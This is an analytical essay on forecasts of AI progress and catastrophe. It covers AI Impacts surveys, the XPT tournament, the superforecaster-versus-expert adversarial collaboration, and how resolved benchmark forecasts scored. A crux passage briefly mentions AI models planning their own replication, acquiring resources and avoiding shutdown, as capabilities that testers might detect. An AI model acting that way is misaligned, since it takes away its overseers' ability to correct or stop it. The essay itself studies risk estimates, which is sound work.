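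That division matters for the AI Impacts surveys, which invite people who have recently published in six leading journals and conferences. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), frontier companies now publish less there, so their staff are probably under-represented. If those staff share the views of the laboratory researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, including more of them would shift the survey's forecasts toward faster progress.

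### How people select themselves

A field's median risk estimate can be high or low because of who joined it, even if nobody learned anything about the risk after joining. Suppose that, of 1,000 computer science graduates, 900 put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 100 put it at 30%. Half of the worried graduates go into AI safety, and so do 2% of the others. The safety field then has 50 worried people and 18 unworried ones, so its median is 30%, while the median among everyone else is 1%. A journalist who polled both groups might conclude that the safety specialists had learned something that raised their estimates, but they held those estimates before they joined.

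Selection can also lower estimates, if people who fear AI refuse to build it. But some of them join laboratories to reduce the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in the Palisade interviews, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work made it less likely. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50%. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence of what the average laboratory employee believes.

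Survey results can depend greatly on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question about existential risk adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who chose to attend an event on existential risk were probably also more worried to begin with.

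AI Impacts' own response rates were 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so critics suspect the same problem there. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts points out that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Its best reply is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as for all respondents.

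So a motivated minority of worried researchers probably didn't produce the median. The check doesn't rule out that researchers who have thought about the danger and dismissed it now ignore surveys on the subject. The result also makes the 5% look less like expertise. If people who can barely remember discussing the issue give the same median as the whole field, 5% may just be what a technically educated person says when unsure. Respondents who had thought about the issue a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, perhaps because thinking about it raised their estimates, or because worried people think about it more.

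### Whether the numbers are settled judgements

AI Impacts has repeatedly tested whether small changes in wording alter researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some participants when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider only whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines.

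These are the years by which researchers, taken together, gave each development a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row is the most recent, although Portfolio reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and didn't publish them until September 2026.

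Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation as soon as they can do every task. In 2024, researchers expected machines to master all tasks in 18 years, but all occupations 56 years after that. AI Impacts randomly assigns researchers to the two questions, so the two groups should be much alike, and the gap most likely comes from the questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. The tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the occupations question lacked. Before answering the occupations question, but not the tasks question, participants considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much such work involves. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggests that people read "task" as a small, self-contained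 piece of work and thought that some parts of a job weren't part of any task. Participants may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

Even the tasks question got different answers depending on how it was asked. Half the participants in 2023 gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half gave the years by which they expected the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years for a 50% chance, and the second group's implied 17. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they didn't know which was more accurate, so 2047 is a compromise that neither group's answers support. To get a single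 date, they also had to fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls.

The distant dates also moved much more than the near ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for all tasks came 13 years closer and the date for all occupations 48 years closer. The dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, came only one year closer on average. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys gave researchers good reason to update, but it is hard to see what they could have learned in 14 months that changed the date for all occupations so much and the dates for particular tasks so little.

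The estimates of extinction contain a similar inconsistency. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and another for the chance that human inability to control AI would do so. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first, but the median was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. Tetlock's experts made the same sort of error about the break-up of Canada.

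In 2024 the median for AI advances rose from 5% to 10%, but concern may not have doubled. Researchers favour round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023 between 41% and 51% of participants gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in 2024 the share was 51% across all versions combined. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The largest known effect of this kind comes from an experiment on members of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who were asked in the ordinary way. A change that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. The experiment changed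 both the examples and the response format, so it can't separate their effects, and the lightning figure may have pulled the answers down.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made the same kind of error. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many researchers gave 10% or more. The group also notes that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and that the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones. These objections are reasonable, and researchers are more used to numbers than the public is. But even a format effect about a sixth as strong, in orders of magnitude, would be as large as the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT.

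### What superforecasters lack

Superforecasters have practised giving probabilities far more than most researchers, which may protect them from the crudest of these errors. Sempere, writing as a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, lists several other limitations of superforecasters in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*.

Forecasters tend to spend fairly little time on each question, because forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all, and the scoring on Metaculus, a popular forecasting site, encouraged people to answer many questions. This works well enough for an election with plenty of polls, but on a question about AI, a person may need weeks of reading to tell which arguments matter. Good forecasters also tend to drop the hobby as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable.

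Forecasters who spend little time on AI usually have little technical knowledge of it, though there are exceptions, such as McCluskey. A generalist can extend a straight trend line on a benchmark chart without understanding why it has been straight, and so may not know what would change the trend. But deep knowledge of the subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has specialised in the dangers of advanced AI, failed to predict the rise of large language models. He suspects that nobody has yet thought of the correct hypothesis about AI, in which case careful updating among the known hypotheses can't lead forecasters to it.

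Forecasters may also learn the wrong habits from short-term questions. Expecting things to change more slowly than people think is a good rule over a few months but may be a bad one over decades. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is right, but someone who says 0% gets a slightly better Brier score in every quiet year. The chance of ten quiet years is about 82%, so the 0% forecaster will probably have the better record after a decade. If the catastrophe happens once in 50 years, as expected, the total penalties will be 1.00 for the 0% forecaster and 0.98 for the 2% forecaster. A log score would give the 0% forecaster an infinite penalty, but only after the catastrophe.

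Forecasters select themselves too. According to Sempere, Samotsvety's members think AI is fairly likely to transform the world, while the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were more doubtful. Members of both groups have good records on short-term questions, so "the superforecasters' view" of AI depends partly on which superforecasters someone asks.

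## Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree about catastrophe, and what the disagreement shows

In the 2022 XPT, superforecasters and experts had four months to change one another's minds about AI, with prizes for good arguments, but their views ended about as far apart as they had started. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project the next year to find out why.

### The tournament

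The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but the same summary counts AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.) About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on other dangers or on existential risk in general.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. In the fourth and last stage, teams could read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts.

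For dates up to 2030, the organisers could reward accuracy in the ordinary way. For later dates they rewarded people for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say. These were the median forecasts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
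| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction. By 2100, this is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The difference is not large, so they disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

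The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously, and thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every other extinction risk, though by smaller margins. Some of the gap over AI may therefore come from a general difference in how the two groups think about disasters.

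Timing explains another part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, which reduced the gap between the groups from ninefold to little more than twofold. But fewer than two dozen AI experts answered, and the organisers defined extinction less carefully in this survey than in the tournament.

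### Why so few people moved

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects several complaints about effort in the XPT. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote that comments and chat messages dwindled as the months passed. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped because he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants may have been meeting the arguments about extinction for the first time, with too many other questions to answer. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions, some of which had several dates. Someone who spent 40 hours had about 40 minutes per question, including the debates.

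Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They say the lack of movement is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, rather than weighing the evidence like ideal reasoners, on questions where feedback about their accuracy was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

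That evidence fits the explanation, but it also fits more innocent ones. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make extreme forecasts only about later dates. And people whose colleagues are mostly worried will naturally overestimate how worried everyone else is.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's view. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, with 22 participants. Eleven were "sceptics" who had given AI extinction less than 1% in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven, called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended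 some of them, and the organisers expected all eleven to give more than 10%. Several of the concerned group had strong public forecasting records, so the two sides did not divide neatly into skilled forecasters and AI experts.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

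| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public reacted to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics said. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them.

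Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the disagreement this time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on what was essentially one question, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from places such as Google DeepMind. Pairs of participants from opposing sides also met by video every two weeks. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

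The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should count for little without real examples. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right, that nobody knows how to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), and that competition makes developers careless. The sceptics were multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster, while the concerned group were multiplying the probabilities that safeguards would hold. Suppose, with invented numbers and independent steps, that extinction needs five steps with a 50% chance each. Its probability is then about 3%. If survival instead needs five safeguards to hold, with a 90% chance each, the probability of disaster is 41%. These answers are more than ten times apart, although none of the individual probabilities looks unreasonable.

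The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the sceptics. So the sceptics' low estimates of extinction risk did not come only from expecting a few people in remote places to survive.

### Looking for a crux

A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's view of the distant one. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 candidates, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. People spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four.

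Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, and that it would raise her estimate to 30%. Her estimate today has to equal the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise she would already expect to be more worried (or less) in 2030, and should change her estimate now. If x is her estimate when the sign does not appear, then

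0.20 = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7x, which gives x = 0.11/0.7 ≈ 0.157.

If 2030 passes without the sign, her estimate must therefore fall to about 15.7%. People are inconsistent if they treat a warning as important evidence but its absence as no evidence at all.

Rosenberg and colleagues rate a crux by how much information a person expects to gain from it, on a logarithmic scale. Our forecaster expects a log score of −0.500 if she relies on her 20% forecast, and −0.488 if she first learns whether the sign has appeared. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would give her a score of zero, so this crux provides only about 2.5% of the improvement that certainty would.

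That is about as good as the best result the project found for a whole group. For the median concerned participant, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own estimates. It took that person 2.4% of the way. For the median sceptic, the best question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would by then put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and it took that person 1.15% of the way. Both groups would be moved most by people like themselves changing their minds. This may be sensible, since such people would presumably have a reason, but we don't know what that reason would be.

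Sceptics were bound to have trouble finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change their forecasts. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't, without contradicting herself, see more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. A positive finding would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. But for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer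 was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates of catastrophe only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Sometimes the groups agreed on how likely an event was but disagreed about whether it mattered. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would accept a theoretical solution to it. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), but neither group's median estimate of catastrophe depended much on whether it did.

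Several popular topics of public debate turned out to be useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would have changed their forecast of catastrophe if US growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if a law required tests before AI systems are released. A better-worded question might have shifted their forecasts more, and the organisers never asked how people would react to several surprises at once. Even so, events by 2030 will probably not settle much of the disagreement between the two groups.

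### Agreement over longer periods

The two groups were much closer on some questions about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

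The organisers then asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of bad outcomes that included AI halving the population or making human life miserable. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100. The sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 far lower than that, partly because it is a narrower outcome and partly, it seems, because they expected most of the danger to come later.

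So the disagreement is largely about dates, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this decade. Agreement about the next thousand years doesn't make either group more credible, since nobody has practice at forecasting that far ahead. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. A reader commenting under the summary Hadshar worked on put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to good AI advisers.

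### Whether a hundredfold gap means that nobody knows

The final medians, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of more than 160. A gap this large can seem to show that neither group has any knowledge of the question, since knowledge should have brought intelligent people closer together after weeks of study.

The factor of 160 is partly a result of recruitment, because the organisers chose people whose views were far apart. The XPT did not choose participants that way, so its eightfold gap on extinction is a fairer measure. But even a real hundredfold gap would show only that the two groups can't both be close to the best available estimate. That is good reason to worry about relying on either group, though one of them may still be excellent at forecasting.

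Someone who can't tell whether to believe the superforecasters or the AI experts is in nearly the same position as someone who knows that both groups are guessing. The difference is that the first person has a reason to look for more evidence about the groups.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is the wrong way to express this kind of uncertainty. If a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, a person could reasonably be 1/6 confident of rolling a star while accepting that the chance might be as high as 4/6. CSET thinks ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends methods that report both the level of confidence and how high the chance might be.

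A range reports the two groups' views more accurately than a single number, but somebody still has to decide which possibilities to include. A range covering all 22 participants' final estimates would run from 0.0001% to 55%, which is so wide that hardly anyone would have to change a plan because of it.

Disagreement also reflects only part of forecasters' uncertainty, since a panel could agree perfectly and still be very unsure. Tetlock and Karger report that, across LEAP's questions, about half the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

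### Whether failure to converge shows different priors

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look strange. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains it, rational people must end up with the same probabilities if they started with the same ones and if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them.

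Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Ann then sees evidence that multiplies the odds by four, which takes her to 31%. Ben sees unrelated evidence that divides them by four, which takes him to about 3%. When Ann hears Ben's number, she can work out how strong his evidence was, even if he never describes it. Ben can do the same with hers. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so Ann and Ben both return to 10%. If they still say 31% and 3%, at least one of Aumann's conditions does not hold.

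The disagreement in the collaboration probably owed a lot to different starting points. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Eight weeks of discussion gave nobody a decisive reason to switch reference classes. Such starting points are still open to some argument. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

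Distrust probably played a part too. The median sceptic's estimate would not have changed if leading alignment researchers had halved theirs, but it would have risen to 1% if superforecasters had become much more worried. Discounting the researchers' estimates is reasonable for someone who thinks they joined the field because they were already worried, but it is circular if the only reason for distrusting them is that their estimates are high.

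*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but, as in the AI Impacts surveys, people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about the subject. The collaboration is a small test of the first explanation. Its sceptics spent some 80 hours on the subject and their median forecast barely moved, so unfamiliarity can't have been their main reason for doubt. But the organisers had chosen people who had remained sceptical through months of argument in the XPT, and others might have been easier to persuade.

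This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new studies on the point in dispute. The participants in the AI project had no experiment to run, so it is not very surprising that they changed their minds even less, and this is probably weak evidence about which side was right.

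### Agreement among people who share their sources

Each group's median looks more impressive because so many people stand behind it, but Goldman's point about gurus and their followers applies here too. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, the average of n people is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the XPT's 30 AI experts are worth 1.9 independent people and its 88 superforecasters are worth 2.0. Nearly tripling the size of the group adds almost nothing.

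Nobody knows the real correlations, but there are signs of shared influence on both sides. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of those experts had probably read the same few books and essays about AI risk. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They have also learned similar habits, such as starting from a base rate. The XPT had everyone forecast alone first, which stopped people from copying their teammates but didn't remove the influence of what they had already read.

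Agreement based on a shared source is only as reliable as the source. Thirty astronomers who use the same star catalogue will agree about where a star is, and they will be right, because the catalogue has been checked. Nobody has been able to check the shared source for forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

### Combining the two groups

Readers who can't choose between the groups may want to combine their forecasts, but the result depends on the method. Averaging the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.7%. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 1.1%. The odds are 3/97, or 0.0309, for the experts and 0.38/99.62, or 0.0038, for the superforecasters. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which converts to a probability of about 1.1%.

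The further apart the estimates are, the more the method matters:

| Method | XPT medians for extinction (3% and 0.38%) | Collaboration medians for existential catastrophe (20% and 0.12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 1.7% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean, then squared odds | 0.012% | 0.03% |

The simple average makes sense if you think one group is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. The geometric mean makes sense if you think both groups have read the same evidence imperfectly, and that one is as likely to have doubled the true odds as the other is to have halved them. The last row uses extremizing, which worked well for the Good Judgment Project. It makes sense if the groups have different evidence pointing the same way, which seems unlikely here.

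On ordinary questions, past accuracy gives some guidance on whether to combine forecasts by median or mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on ForecastBench, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.111 and their mean forecast 0.112, where lower is better. For members of the public, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. The median therefore seems a little safer, especially when some forecasts are far from the rest. But those questions resolved soon, and the choice of method made almost no difference for the superforecasters. On the collaboration's numbers, it changes the combined forecast sixfold, or much more if someone extremizes.

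A combined median also depends on the size of each group. The XPT had almost three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answering about AI, so the median of all their forecasts would fall among the superforecasters' numbers. If the organisers had instead recruited 88 AI experts and 30 superforecasters, the combined median would have been higher, even with no new evidence about AI. Giving each group equal weight avoids this problem, but it assumes that the groups are equally trustworthy, which is the point in dispute.

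### Whether the groups have moved closer since 2022

LEAP now tracks the two groups' views of AI over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that questioning the same people again may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. It published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

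Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved, mostly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts' earlier position. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from the technology of the decade in the first survey to the technology of the century in 2026, which was also the experts' most common choice that year.

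The two groups hardly disagreed about AGI. The median forecast in each group was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

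The institute's account of the survey includes no question about catastrophe, so these results do not show that the groups' views on it have converged. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. LEAP's experts are also different people from the XPT's, and include many economists and policy specialists who may never have been especially worried about extinction.

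Still, the new dates should have some effect on the superforecasters' estimates. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2047, implies about a 40% chance by 2047. In the survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance if AGI arrived by 2070. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%, which is more than the 0.225% the same respondents had given overall, even without counting AGI that arrives after 2047. The calculation mixes different people and somewhat different definitions of AGI. But superforecasters who now expect AGI that soon, and whose estimates of extinction have not risen since 2022, must have become more confident that people would survive it.

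## How both groups have scored on AI questions that have resolved

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but the XPT participants who made them also answered many questions about the next few years. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published accuracy scores for the first 38 of these questions to resolve, which covered AI, climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

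### The first 38 questions

Superforecasters scored almost exactly as well as experts did on questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. That is roughly the gap between the median forecaster and one who beats 57% of forecasters, and it could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that would beat only about 3% of participants.

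Both groups therefore had an advantage over most educated people, but the typical participant still didn't beat two very simple rules. One rule predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions suit simple rules. Even so, the typical participant's forecasts in either group were fairly close to unfounded speculation on these 38 questions.

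Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Asking several people from either group would therefore have helped far more than choosing between one superforecaster and one expert. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

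The institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
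| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Both groups had put the chance of each of the four results below 50%, but the experts' estimates were clearly higher.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters were closer both times, but their carbon removal forecast was still about 32 times the actual amount.

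These results make it harder to attribute the experts' lead on AI to their knowledge of AI. Experts in any field may tend to expect its technology to advance quickly, perhaps partly because people choose fields whose prospects they believe in. That bias would make them look well informed if progress was fast, but naive otherwise. The XPT's AI experts may have led because their bias matched the pace of AI progress in this period. The results on two climate questions are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it.

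### What the four AI results are worth

If the four results were independent, the evidence from each would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The results would then be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Someone who started with no preference between the two groups' forecasts of AI progress would now be more than 98% sure that the experts' were better.

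But the results were surely not independent. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected, which raised scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading together. Anyone who did not foresee this was likely to be wrong on all four questions. If the four results count as one surprise, they provide only as much evidence as one typical question. The fourth root of 65 is about 2.8, so the odds in the experts' favour fall to roughly 3 to 1.

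The truth probably lies between these figures. For N questions with a correlation of r between them, the effective sample size follows the formula used earlier for groups of people:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Raising 2.8 to the power of the effective sample size gives a rough idea of what the four results are worth:

| Correlation between questions | Effective number of questions | Odds in favour of the experts |
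|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

Another way to treat the four results as one surprise is to assume that any AI good enough for Olympiad gold would also have reached the three benchmark scores. The probability of all four is then the probability of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. That favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, similar to the previous answer.

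Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is hard to believe it was below 0.5, so a ratio between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 seems fair. That is useful but modest evidence. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the benchmark percentages are probably each group's chance of a score at least as high as the real one. If so, someone who had predicted impossibly fast progress would have done even better by this measure.

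A much larger test is due in 2030, when Bostrom is to say whether AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would say yes by then, and the experts gave 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

The XPT had only about 30 AI specialists, who made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. LEAP, which began in June 2025, has a much larger and more varied panel. Tetlock and Karger count 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers among its experts. They wanted the kind of people a government would consult. For comparison, they recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

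The organisers pay experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The superforecasters nevertheless spent longer on the first three surveys, a median of 90 minutes on each compared with the experts' 44.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. The organisers weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. But if the laboratory staff with the most striking inside knowledge were too busy or too discreet to reply, giving more weight to their colleagues' answers wouldn't recover that knowledge.

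Benjamin Todd, a writer who is on the panel, has compared several of its forecasts with what happened. The latest FrontierMath score below and the date of the first Millennium Prize solution come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
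| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, in human working time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
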